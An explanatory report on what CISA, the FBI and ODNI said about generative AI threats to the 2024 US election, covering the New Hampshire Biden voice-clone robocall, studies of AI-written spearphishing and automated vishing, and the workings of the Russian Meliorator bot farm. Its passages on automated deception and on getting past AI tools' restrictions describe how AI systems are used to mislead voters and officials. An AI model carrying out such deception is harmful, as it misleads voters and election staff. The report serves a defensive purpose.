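# What CISA, the FBI and ODNI said about AI threats to the 2024 US election

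## Who was responsible for warning about the 2024 election

The US presidential election of November 5, 2024 was the first since generative AI tools became widely available to the public. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code from patterns in existing data. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told election officials and voters how generative AI might affect the election, as did the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the intelligence agencies' coordinating body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The three bodies broadly judged that AI would amplify risks election officials already knew about rather than create new ones.

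The states run US elections through thousands of local jurisdictions. At the federal level, CISA, the FBI and ODNI could advise local officials, investigate crimes and publish what the intelligence agencies had learned.

### What each body did

The division of labor goes back to the 2016 election, when Russia interfered in two different ways. Russian actors scanned state election systems and tried to get into them. Russia also tried to influence the election and, US intelligence agencies later assessed, to "undermine public faith" in American democracy.

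The attempts on election systems led to the creation of CISA. In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security designated election infrastructure as critical infrastructure. Election infrastructure means the systems, sites and offices that officials use to register voters, cast and count ballots, and report results. The designation gave states and counties access to protections the department already offered other public and private bodies, such as threat monitoring, vulnerability assessments and help after an attack. Norden (2026) told a forum of House Democrats in *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* that Congress created CISA within the department in 2018 and made it mainly responsible for this support. Norden runs the elections program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute.

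CISA's services were voluntary. In her *Opening Statement* to a Senate hearing in May 2024, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said the agency had done more than 340 cybersecurity assessments and 520 physical security assessments since the start of 2023. CISA also sent weekly reports on security weaknesses to nearly 1,000 election organizations and held 70 tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. Easterly mentioned generative AI only once, as something that could worsen foreign efforts to undermine confidence in elections, and described physical threats against election officials as perhaps more concerning. CISA had addressed AI at greater length in a fact sheet that January.

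The FBI investigated crimes and foreign operations. For example, when polling places received more than 200 bomb threats on and after Election Day, FBI agents investigated those that seemed to come from abroad, according to Norden. The bureau also issued public warnings, including *Just So You Know*, a joint announcement with CISA that alerted the public to foreign disinformation before the election and in the days after it.

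ODNI coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Its Foreign Malign Influence Center combined those agencies' intelligence on foreign attempts to sway Americans and published assessments during the campaign. Congress established the center after the agencies' findings about Russia in 2016, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024) recounts. By law, the center was the government's main organization for analyzing such intelligence and had to give Congress and policymakers "indications and warnings" as well as full assessments, according to the Congressional Research Service.

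In practice the roles overlapped. In April 2024, for example, CISA published the three bodies' joint guidance for election officials on how foreign influence operations might target election infrastructure. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has dissolved the center and cut back CISA's election work.

### Influence, interference and three kinds of harm

ODNI distinguished between election "interference" and "influence." Interference meant trying to disrupt or alter the conduct of the election itself, such as registration, voting or counting. Influence meant trying to shape what voters think or how far they trust the election. Officials could therefore report, in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024), that they had seen no foreign actor trying to interfere, even though Russia, Iran and China were all engaged in some form of influence.

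A foreign influence operation is a foreign state's covert or deceptive effort to shape voters' views or their confidence in the election. ODNI's formal term was "foreign malign influence." Its *Election Security* page defined this as "subversive, undeclared, coercive, or criminal activities" that foreign governments, non-state groups or their proxies use to further their own interests by changing what people in another country think or do. The definition does not cover Americans who, acting on their own, deceive other Americans.

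Hacking does not always count as interference under these definitions. A foreign service might break into a campaign's email to find and leak embarrassing documents, or to learn which messages would work on which voters. ODNI treated such theft as a possible aid to influence and cautioned that it did not necessarily mean anyone was trying to affect the conduct of the election. Officials also watched for "perception hacking," in which an adversary falsely claims to have interfered, because such claims can damage confidence even if every ballot is safe.

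The possible harms from AI can be sorted by their target. One is a breach of election systems, in which an intruder gets into a voter registration database or a website that reports results, perhaps using AI-written malicious code. This is the harm closest to what ODNI calls interference.

Another threat is the deception of election staff, usually through spearphishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to one recipient to obtain access or information. A county clerk might receive an email that seems to come from the county's software supplier and asks for a password. Generative AI can write such messages fluently and in bulk. Voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person to generate speech that sounds like them, lets a caller imitate the clerk's supervisor by telephone. Deceiving staff is often a step towards breaching a system, but it can do damage alone, for example if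 a poll worker follows a false instruction to close early.

The remaining harm is deceiving voters about candidates or about when, where and whether to vote. Deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic video, audio or images of things that did not happen, mostly belong in this category. People can spread them without touching a voting machine or fooling an official, so a statement that election infrastructure was unharmed can be true even if voters were misled.

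### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known attempt to deceive voters with AI in 2024 was an automated call that thousands of voters received on Sunday, January 21, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. The voice sounded like President Joe Biden's, but he had not recorded the message. It dismissed Republican efforts to recruit Democrats as "malarkey," a word Biden often uses, and urged listeners to save their vote for the general election, saying, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." Voting in a primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in November.

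Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, was behind the calls. Investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, reconstructed his actions from emails, texts and an interview with him, and published their account in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024). On Friday, Kramer asked a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, to arrange a Sunday-night robocall. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who was familiar with AI software. The magician used a voice-generation tool from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. Kramer then gave Voice Broadcasting the audio, a list of likely Democratic voters and a number to display as the caller ID. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, the company had placed 9,581 calls.

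Kramer deliberately chose the displayed number, which he had found in campaign finance filings. It belonged to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair who was leading a drive to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot. Confused voters began calling the number within minutes, and the next morning the organizer reported the matter to the state attorney general's office as voter suppression and "election interference." The organizer was using the term in its ordinary sense, which is broader than ODNI's. In ODNI's terms, the call was closer to influence, because it worked by changing what people believed and did not affect registration, voting or counting.

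The magician, Paul Carpenter, later said that the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, figures that Tuquero (2024) repeated in *'Not the AI election'* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. These are Carpenter's own estimates, though the 76 minutes between the two emails are consistent with the time he gave. They cover only the recording. Kramer paid Carpenter $150, and the calls also needed a voter list, a calling company and someone who knew whose phone number New Hampshire Democrats would trust. Carpenter told reporters he had thought Kramer worked for the Biden campaign and wanted to spare Biden a trip to the studio, according to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024).

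Deceptive robocalls were not new. In 2020, two conservative hoaxers sent calls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection, as Swenson (2026) recalled for the Associated Press in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*. In New Hampshire, AI made it possible to imitate the president cheaply and convincingly, which fits the federal judgment that AI would amplify known risks.

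It is much harder to say how many people stayed home because of the Biden call. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate. The three voters who later sued Kramer all realized the voice was fake, and all voted, but people who sue over a fake call are unlikely to be typical of those who heard it.

Kramer was a domestic consultant, not a foreign agent, so the case lay outside the remit of ODNI's center, which dealt with foreign actors. It also involved no breach of the systems that CISA helped to protect. The FCC's enforcement staff investigated it with New Hampshire's attorney general, a task force of other state attorneys general, the US Justice Department and a telephone industry group that traces calls. Carpenter went public on February 23, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. Kramer had done ballot-access work for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger in the primary, but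 said the Phillips campaign knew nothing of the calls. He said he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI, but the FCC concluded that he had set out to deter people from voting.

### The ban on AI voices and the cases against Kramer

On February 8, 2024, eighteen days after the calls, the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" apply to AI-generated voices. Such calls remained legal under the same restrictions as other automated calls, as lawyers at the firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although news reports called the ruling a ban on AI voices in robocalls. The main restriction is that a caller generally needs a person's consent before sending a robocall to a cellphone. Kramer's message was a recording, so the Act arguably covered it even before the ruling.

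In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act. His offense was displaying someone else's number in order to defraud and cause harm, which would have been illegal even if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the telephone network, settled with the agency for $1 million.

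On June 13, 2025, a Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer of all 11 felony charges of voter suppression and all 11 charges of impersonating a candidate, New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. According to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll to which the suppression law did not apply, because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it. His lawyers added that Biden was not a declared candidate there and that the message never gave Biden's name. These arguments had little to do with AI, so the acquittal provides little evidence of how a jury would treat a cloned voice in an ordinary election.

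Kramer lost the civil case. The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting-rights group, and the three voters had sued him and three companies in March 2024. The companies settled. Two of them, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters," the League reported. Kramer never appeared in court, and on November 21, 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment against him. The judge awarded $7,500 to each voter and barred Kramer from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kramer said he would not pay the award or the FCC's fine.

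The acquittal did not block the civil claims, because they rested on different statutes and needed a lower standard of proof. The court found violations of the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political calls. The League of Women Voters welcomed the ruling as a "critical precedent" against the use of AI to intimidate voters, but it is a weak precedent because the defendant defaulted. A defendant who defaults concedes the facts alleged against him, so nobody argued the other side. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts have split.

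Before the 2026 midterms, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to exempt political organizations from the consent rule so they could call cellphones with artificial or prerecorded voices. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach more voters, including in more languages. Consumer advocates told Swenson to expect a surge of misleading calls just before the vote. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

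## CISA's January 2024 advice to election officials

CISA's fact sheet *Risk in Focus: Generative A.I. and the 2024 Election Cycle* is dated January 18, 2024, three days before the fake Biden call went out in New Hampshire. In it, CISA (2024) told election officials that generative AI "will likely not introduce new risks" that year but might amplify existing risks to election infrastructure. It reasoned that the attacks were familiar, and that AI let people carry them out faster, with more sophistication and at much lower cost. Cait Conley, the CISA adviser who oversaw its election security work, said in June that AI would also bring in more bad actors. "You don't need to know how to code anymore to leverage malware," she said, as Anders (2024) reported in *2024 election will be ‘most complex threat landscape’ ever*.

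CISA judged what kinds of risk AI posed but did not estimate how much AI would amplify them. Its judgment was therefore consistent with either a tenfold rise in convincing phishing emails or a barely noticeable one. It would have been wrong only if AI had made possible an attack unlike any that officials already knew.

### The four targets

CISA grouped the possible attacks by target. It did not rank them, but the attack it listed first for each target gives a fair idea of what concerned the agency.

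| Target | First attack listed | Other attacks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Election processes | False information about when, where or how to vote, spread by chatbots or AI-generated voices and videos | Fake election records; larger and more persuasive foreign influence operations |
| Election offices | Cloned staff voices used to obtain sensitive information | Better spearphishing; malware that evades detection; fake voter calls that tie up phone lines |
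| Election officials | Deepfake videos that harass, impersonate or discredit them | Fake recordings of officials misinforming the public; gathering personal details to publish online |
| Election vendors | Sophisticated phishing of the companies that supply election technology | A fake video in which a vendor casts doubt on the technology's security |

Attackers had already done some of this without AI. A few days before the 2016 election, Russian military intelligence attacked an election vendor, created email addresses that looked like a vendor's, and used them to send malware to 122 local election officials. The FBI later confirmed that the attackers had breached two county offices, according to the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023). In one, in Washington County, Florida, they got into voter files, though there was no evidence that they affected the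 vote count. A language model could have written those emails with less effort, but the attack would have worked the same way.

### What each defense stops

Most of CISA's advice was ordinary cybersecurity practice. Multifactor login requires something besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone, so an attacker who gets a clerk's password through a fake website still can't log in. But the attacker can often trick the clerk into handing over the code too. CISA therefore recommended phishing-resistant methods such as FIDO, a standard in which a physical key or the user's own device completes a login only at the real website's address, so a fake page collects nothing the attacker can use.

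CISA also recommended three standards that make it harder to forge the sender of an email:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, such as a county's.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature, which lets the recipient's mail system check that the message came from the domain that signed it and that nobody altered it on the way.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask other mail systems to reject messages that fail.

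Together, these can stop an outsider from sending mail that appears to come from the county's exact address. They do not stop mail from a hijacked account or from a lookalike address, which the Russian attackers seem to have used in 2016.

CISA's advice on impersonation relied more on office procedure. It advised staff to confirm any request for sensitive information through a second channel, even if the request seemed to come from a colleague. It also advised them, especially while voting is under way, to adopt a rolling passphrase, a changing phrase that only authorized people know.

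CISA also recommended measures to help voters, including the use of .gov addresses for election websites. Only verified US government bodies can use .gov, so a voter who knows this can tell a county's website from a copy at a .com address. In October 2023, only about one in four election office websites used .gov, according to the Brennan Center. CISA also advised offices to publish answers to common questions in advance and build relationships with local media, so that voters and reporters would have something to check a fake against. These measures work only if people look for the official source, and they don't prevent anyone from making a deepfake.

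Finally, CISA suggested CAPTCHAs and similar tests to limit mass automated records requests. Activists who believed the 2020 election was stolen had already overwhelmed offices with copied requests, but officials could save time by coordinating their replies. AI can word every request differently, which makes coordination much harder. The Brennan Center also recommended CAPTCHAs but warned that AI was getting better at passing them.

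### A phone call from the supervisor

Suppose a deputy in a county election office gets a call on the Friday before the election. She hears her supervisor's voice and sees his number on the display. The caller says he can't get into the voter registration system and needs her password and the code on her phone. He then asks for the poll workers' home phone numbers.

An attacker would need little to set this up. Most election officials explain voting procedures in public, so an attacker could clone their voices from recordings, and the New Hampshire case showed that a caller can display someone else's number.

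The deputy probably cannot reliably recognize a cloned voice by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices with software from ElevenLabs, the company whose tool produced the Biden call. Listeners who heard a real recording and a clone of the same person judged them to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. Other listeners, who heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real or AI-generated, recognized the clones about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The clips averaged about five seconds and the speakers were strangers, so a deputy who talks to her supervisor every day might do better.

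If the deputy hangs up and dials the number in the office directory, she reaches the real supervisor, however good the voice clone was. A passphrase also works if she asks for it and nobody has leaked it. In 2024, a Ferrari executive improvised a similar check and foiled an AI voice call by asking a question, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*.

Multifactor login can protect the deputy's account but not the poll workers' numbers. If the office uses codes, she can read one out to the caller, who can then log in. If it uses physical keys, she has no code to give, and the caller can't log in with her password alone. But she is already logged in, so she can still read the numbers to the caller from her screen. Tighter access controls, which CISA also recommended, would protect the numbers only if her job did not require her to see them.

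Email authentication does not protect against the attack, since the caller sends no email. A .gov address, CAPTCHAs and prepared public answers do not protect against it either. CISA's advice to make personal social media accounts private might keep some recordings from an attacker, but not those of public meetings.

The defenses that work depend on the deputy following a procedure under pressure, and training seems to help. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that holds phone conversations by itself and tested it on 240 people playing employees of a fictitious company. It got sensitive information from 77% of those given no warning and 33% of those given the strongest one. The secrets were invented and the system used stock voices, so the rates could be quite different in a real office. Still, a third gave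 in despite an explicit warning, which suggests that a fixed rule about calling back is safer than asking staff to judge each caller.

### How well AI-written phishing works

CISA's warning was a forecast based on what criminals and foreign states had done elsewhere, because it had little direct evidence that attackers would use AI against election offices. In its endnotes, CISA cited cases such as a faked executive's voice that cost a UK company $243,000, scammers who imitated relatives, and a pro-China propaganda network. None of its examples was an attack on a US election office.

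Later experiments give a better idea of how much AI helps with spearphishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups:

- 12% of the control group clicked a link in an ordinary phishing email.
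- 54% clicked in an email written by human experts.
- 54% clicked in emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself.
- 56% clicked when a person could correct the AI tool's work.

Each group had only about 25 members, so one person's click changed the rate by about four percentage points. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tool tailored a message to each recipient. The finding about cost is more robust. Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes per target, and the tool did it for roughly four cents.

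AI did less well in a much larger experiment. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular phishing training. Their system searched the web for each email address, profiled the person and wrote a message, for about three cents a person. About 10% of recipients clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person. A human researcher did best, spending seven minutes on each of 100 targets and getting 24.2% to click.

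The gap in click rates between personalized and generic emails probably overstates the effect of personalization, because the personalized emails could go only to staff with information online, whereas most of the generic ones went to staff without any. When the researchers sent generic emails to some staff with online profiles, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the subgroup. A real attacker might well get a click rate above 10%, because the researchers used small models that ran on a single graphics card and had told staff to expect a phishing exercise. Filtering would not have helped much, as the university's spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate check.

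Staff with the most information online were the least likely to fall for the personalized emails. This seems to be partly because the models wrote vaguer messages when they had more material. The result weakens the case for the Brennan Center's advice that election offices remove personal details from the web to defend against phishing. But stronger models may make better use of long profiles, and removing personal details still makes officials harder to harass.

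University staff may differ from election staff, and a click does not always lead to a breach. But an attacker can email everyone in an office and may need to fool only one person. Czybik and colleagues concluded that some recipients will always click, so organizations should enforce multifactor login and limit what each account can access, both of which CISA had recommended.

### The FBI's warnings about fake officials

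In May 2025, the FBI warned that attackers had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former senior federal or state officials. The attackers would build rapport, suggest moving to another messaging platform and send a malicious link that could give them access to the target's account. They could then use the target's contacts to choose new victims and people to impersonate.

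The FBI had first dated the campaign to April 2025, but in December its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced the activity back to at least 2023, so it overlapped with the 2024 election. The impostors had also posed as senior state officials, and some asked for login codes, much like the caller in the example above. The FBI's advice was similar to CISA's. It told people to call back on a number they had found independently, agree on a secret word with family members, and never share a login code. It also suggested listening closely to tone and word choice, although it admitted that a clone and a real voice "can sound nearly identical."

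Neither notice names an election office as a target, so neither documents an attack that used AI against one in 2024. CISA's fact sheet does not either, but it came out too early to cover most of that year. Whether such an attack took place is still an open question, and it may be hard to settle because a fluent email does not reliably show who or what wrote it, an office may have no recording of a suspicious call, and a clerk who believed a cloned voice might never learn it was fake.

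### Stronger warnings, similar advice

CISA's wording was calmer than that of the Brennan Center, which three months earlier had called generative AI "a major and immediate threat" to election offices and vendors. Yet the experts the center interviewed thought that offices could effectively counter the cybersecurity risks, which resembled those of the previous two decades. One of them, Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called generative AI "really an amplifier," which is almost exactly CISA's position. The two descriptions are compatible, because an old risk can still be a major threat.

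They also recommended largely the same defenses, including multifactor login, .gov addresses, staff training and ways to authenticate election records. The Brennan Center went further in planning for attacks that succeed, calling for more post-election audits that check paper ballots against electronic counts. It was more worried about whether offices could carry out the advice. Nearly half of the offices had at most one full-time employee, and only 29% of local officials in its April 2023 survey knew about CISA's scans for security weaknesses.

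Federal warnings became somewhat sharper that spring. On May 17, the Department of Homeland Security circulated a bulletin stating that AI tools probably gave domestic and foreign actors "enhanced opportunities for interference," which is still a claim about amplification. Margolin and Pezenik (2024) reported in *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* that the department cited the New Hampshire robocall and warned that timing could matter as much as content, because officials need time to debunk a fake.

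Two days earlier, Easterly had told the Senate Intelligence Committee that "Election infrastructure has never been more secure," Fortune (2024) reported. She also called the threats "more complex than ever" and said CISA was encouraging AI companies such as OpenAI to direct users to election information from state officials, according to Nextgov's *Cyber, intel chiefs confident in election security but AI-manipulated content poses challenges* (2024). Senator Marco Rubio asked who would tell the public if a convincing fake video of a candidate appeared within three days of the election. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said she could, but that state or local authorities might sometimes be better placed to do so. A county might therefore have to respond first, which made the prepared answers and media contacts in CISA's fact sheet more important.

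Some states held exercises to prepare. Arizona had held three by that summer, and CISA took part in the state's program, The Cipher Brief (2024) reported. At a May session that included journalists, a nonprofit group made fake content in front of the audience, and a media researcher produced deepfakes of Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, and several county election supervisors. The state's election security chief, Michael Moore, said participants were surprised at how readily available the tools were. North Carolina added misinformation to its existing emergency exercises. Only a few of its 100 counties took part, and the state passed on the lessons to the rest.

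## What ODNI and the FBI reported from July to Election Day

On July 9, 2024, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, began publishing regular updates on foreign threats to the election, as she announced in ODNI's *Statement from Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines* (2024). ODNI issued six updates before Election Day. Its officials also briefed reporters anonymously and made their best-known remarks about AI in those briefings.

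### The "accelerant" remark

The Washington Times (2024) reported that, at the first briefing, an ODNI official called AI a "malign influence accelerant" that let foreign actors tailor fake content more quickly and convincingly. The official's examples came from abroad. In Taiwan, dozens of online videos showed AI-generated newsreaders reading from a book of supposed scandals about a former president, and US agencies thought China was probably responsible. In India, millions of people clicked on AI-generated ads showing politicians discussing controversial issues.

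Calling AI an accelerant implied that Russia, Iran and China would be running influence operations anyway, and that AI made the work quicker. In May, Haines had told senators that generative AI was also increasing the number of actors who could run such operations, according to ODNI.

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) did not mention AI by name. It reported that Russian influence-for-hire firms had "used improved tools to tailor content" for Americans, and that Chinese government bodies were working with a technology company to create content more efficiently. Either could have involved AI. Officials said they had issued twice as many warnings to candidates, election offices and other targets as in the previous cycle, according to ABC News' *Russia is relying on unwitting Americans to spread election disinformation*. The increase suggests more foreign activity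 or closer attention to it, but doesn't show how much AI contributed.

### The Russian bot farm

On the day of the first briefing, the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian bot farm, a system for creating and running fake social media accounts in bulk. A deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had led its development from 2022. In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organization with the Kremlin's approval and funding. Its members, who included RT employees, used the bot farm to spread disinformation.

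The software, called Meliorator, worked only on X, although its developers meant to extend it to other platforms. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), which Dutch and Canadian agencies helped write, describes how it worked:

1. An operator chose a type of persona, which the software called a "soul." The software filled in details such as a location, political views and a biography.
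2. The software registered an X account for the persona, using an email address on a server the operators controlled. When X emailed a verification code, a program read the code and sent it back.
3. The software routed each account through an internet address that matched its supposed location.
4. The operator assigned "thoughts," which were scripted actions such as posting, liking or sharing, to one persona or a whole group.

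Of the three types of persona, the most active had full profiles with AI-generated photos. The second type had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. The operators built the third type without AI, from data collected by a web crawler and other sources, and the FBI thought these personas looked the most legitimate. AI's role may have been fairly modest, since the FBI identified the tool that produced the photos and biographies as Faker, open-source software that programmers normally use to fill test databases with invented names and addresses.

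The FBI seized two internet domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com, and searched 968 X accounts. X had already suspended many of the accounts and voluntarily suspended the rest, though some news reports, including VOA's *Russian election meddlers hurting Biden, helping Trump, US intelligence warns* (2024), wrongly stated that the government had seized them too. Losing the domains probably hurt the operators more than losing the accounts. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* described an affidavit in which an FBI official explained that without them, the operators could not receive X's verification codes or use email addresses at those domains to register new accounts.

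The case is better evidence of AI-assisted propaganda than of an attempt to sway the 2024 election. The posts the Justice Department gave as examples dated from October and November 2023 and mostly defended Russia's position on Ukraine, often with videos of Vladimir Putin. One account posed as a constituent and replied to a candidate for federal office, but none of the examples were about voting. The department did not report how many people had seen the posts.

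### The September 23 update

ODNI mentioned AI only once in its September 6 update, when it reported that Iran was using AI to help publish fake news articles. The next update, on September 23, was the only one of the six to make AI its main subject.

In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), the agencies judged that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations," but that they had not so far seen it "revolutionize such operations." Officials had previously described AI in elections overseas. Now, one told reporters, "this is now happening here," according to Michigan Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024). ODNI described what each country was doing:

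- **Russia** had produced the most AI content about the election, and had done so in text, images, audio and video. Some of it depicted prominent Americans. It favored Donald Trump, attacked Kamala Harris and the Democrats, and played on divisive issues such as immigration.
- **Iran** had used AI to help write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. The content dealt with the candidates and polarizing subjects such as the war in Gaza, and it targeted voters across the political spectrum.
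- **China** was using AI to improve its image worldwide and inflame US arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion. Pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures. ODNI had not seen China use AI in any operation aimed at the election's outcome.

ODNI gave no figures for any of this. It also noted that Russia's AI content varied in how widely it had been released and spread, so Russia, which made the most, did not necessarily reach the most voters with it.

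Officials explained part of their reasoning to reporters. The AI content was "not as believable as you might expect," one said in CyberScoop's *Adversaries’ generative AI use isn’t fooling the masses*, and detection tools could often identify it. This is reasonable evidence that much of the content was poor, but weaker evidence that all of it was, because officials might not have counted fakes good enough to evade the tools.

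Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, had reached a similar view. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said that crowds on social media were very good at spotting deepfakes, but that people were easier to fool when alone. He also said that subtle changes to real video worked better than fully AI-generated video. ODNI attributed altered videos of Harris's speeches to Russian actors, who may have used ordinary editing tools or AI.

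Officials would not discuss the scope or impact of the operations, partly because measuring them would have meant monitoring Americans' protected speech. They therefore assessed how foreign actors worked but did not estimate how many voters those actors had persuaded.

### The three conditions

ODNI wrote that the risk from foreign AI content depended on whether foreign actors could do three things:

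- get past the restrictions built into many AI tools without detection
- develop sophisticated models of their own
- target and spread the content strategically

Many commercial tools refuse some requests for fake material about real politicians, and the companies that run them can ban users they catch. An actor can make good fakes either by getting past these restrictions or by building its own model, which avoids them. Targeting and distribution matter either way, because even a perfect deepfake does little harm if hardly anyone sees it.

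An official told reporters, "Foreign actors are behind in each of these three areas." The written update did not include that sentence, and officials gave little detail to support it. For example, they did not explain whether adapting a freely downloadable model counted as developing one's own. Adapting such a model is much easier than building one from scratch, and no company can refuse the user's requests.

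The claim about distribution is the hardest to reconcile with the other evidence. ODNI was watching for foreign actors to spread AI content through prominent figures, fake accounts, imitation news sites or supposed leaks. Russia was already spreading other false material in some of these ways, and posts about one fake story had received millions of views. Russian actors clearly knew how to find an audience, so if they lagged in distributing AI content, it was probably because the content was poor or they had chosen to promote something else.

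### October's warnings

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), published on October 7, covered congressional races and did not mention AI. Two weeks later, in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), the agencies forecast that foreign influence efforts would intensify, particularly on social media, and that some posts were "likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced." ODNI did not revise its September judgment.

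Between those updates, on October 18, the FBI and CISA published the last of four "Just So You Know" announcements. The first three covered ransomware, attacks that flood websites with traffic, and false claims that hackers had stolen voter data, according to CISA's *Election Threat Updates*. These announcements were meant to reassure voters that such incidents would not compromise the voting process.

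The fourth dealt with foreign disinformation, including the use of generative AI. CISA and the FBI wrote that AI tools had "lowered the barrier" to more sophisticated influence campaigns, and that foreign actors were using them to make fake articles, pictures, audio and video "at greater speed and scale." They described this as "exacerbating pre-existing tactics," repeating the argument that AI amplifies existing threats. They also called the new material "more compelling," whereas ODNI's official had stressed that it was unconvincing. Both could be right if AI fakes had improved but were still less convincing than officials had feared.

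Most of the announcement's examples did not depend on AI. These included imitation news sites at addresses such as washingtonpost.pm, and nearly $10 million that employees of a Russian state outlet had channeled to a US company to spread pro-Russian narratives. The AI examples were the bot farm and Iran, which the FBI and CISA said was "probably" using generative AI. In September, ODNI had said without qualification that Iran was using it.

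The FBI and CISA advised voters to look for labels on AI-generated content and to check claims with state and local election officials. Labels don't help with a video of a real person reading a false script, but checking with election officials can, as it did a week later in Pennsylvania.

### Actors, props and fake ballots

CISA, the FBI and ODNI issued joint statements about Iran in August and September, after Iranian hackers, according to ODNI, stole material from Trump's campaign and emailed some of it to people in Biden's. They issued three more in the last two weeks before the election, mainly about Russia.

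On October 24, a fake video spread on X that showed a person opening mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and tearing up those marked for Trump. Members of the public reported it, and local officials debunked it within three hours, according to *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (Goldin, Catalini and Swenson, 2024). The next day, ODNI, the FBI and CISA said that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" it (ODNI, 2024).

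On November 1, the agencies attributed two more videos to Russia, ODNI reported. In one, people who said they were from Haiti claimed to be voting illegally in several Georgia counties. The other accused someone linked to the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer. On November 4, the agencies also attributed to Russia a fake interview about election fraud in Arizona and an article claiming that officials in swing states planned to rig the vote. They warned that such material could incite violence against election officials, according to ODNI.

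None of the three statements mentions AI. "Manufactured" could describe either a filmed scene or an AI-generated one, so other sources are needed to establish how Russian influence actors made each video. According to Fortune (2024), researchers linked several of the videos to a Russian network that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 and others call CopyCop. Darren Linvill, whose center at Clemson University first identified the network, told Tuquero (2024) that it "routinely employs actors" from the immigrant community in St. Petersburg.

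| Video | Evidence of how it was made | Staged? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman says Harris injured her in a 2011 hit-and-run | ODNI called it staged, and officials said it did not use AI; Microsoft said the woman was an actor | Yes |
| A person tears up Trump ballots in Pennsylvania | The envelopes were physical props with the wrong color and finish; two forensics experts thought it was not AI-generated | Almost certainly |
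| Supposed Haitian immigrants claim to vote illegally in Georgia | Linvill linked its style and production to Storm-1516 | Probably |
| A man accuses Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of sexual abuse | ODNI found signs of manipulation in material accusing Walz but did not specify the method | Unclear |
| An interviewee alleges election fraud in Arizona | Officials called it manufactured but did not specify the method | Unclear |

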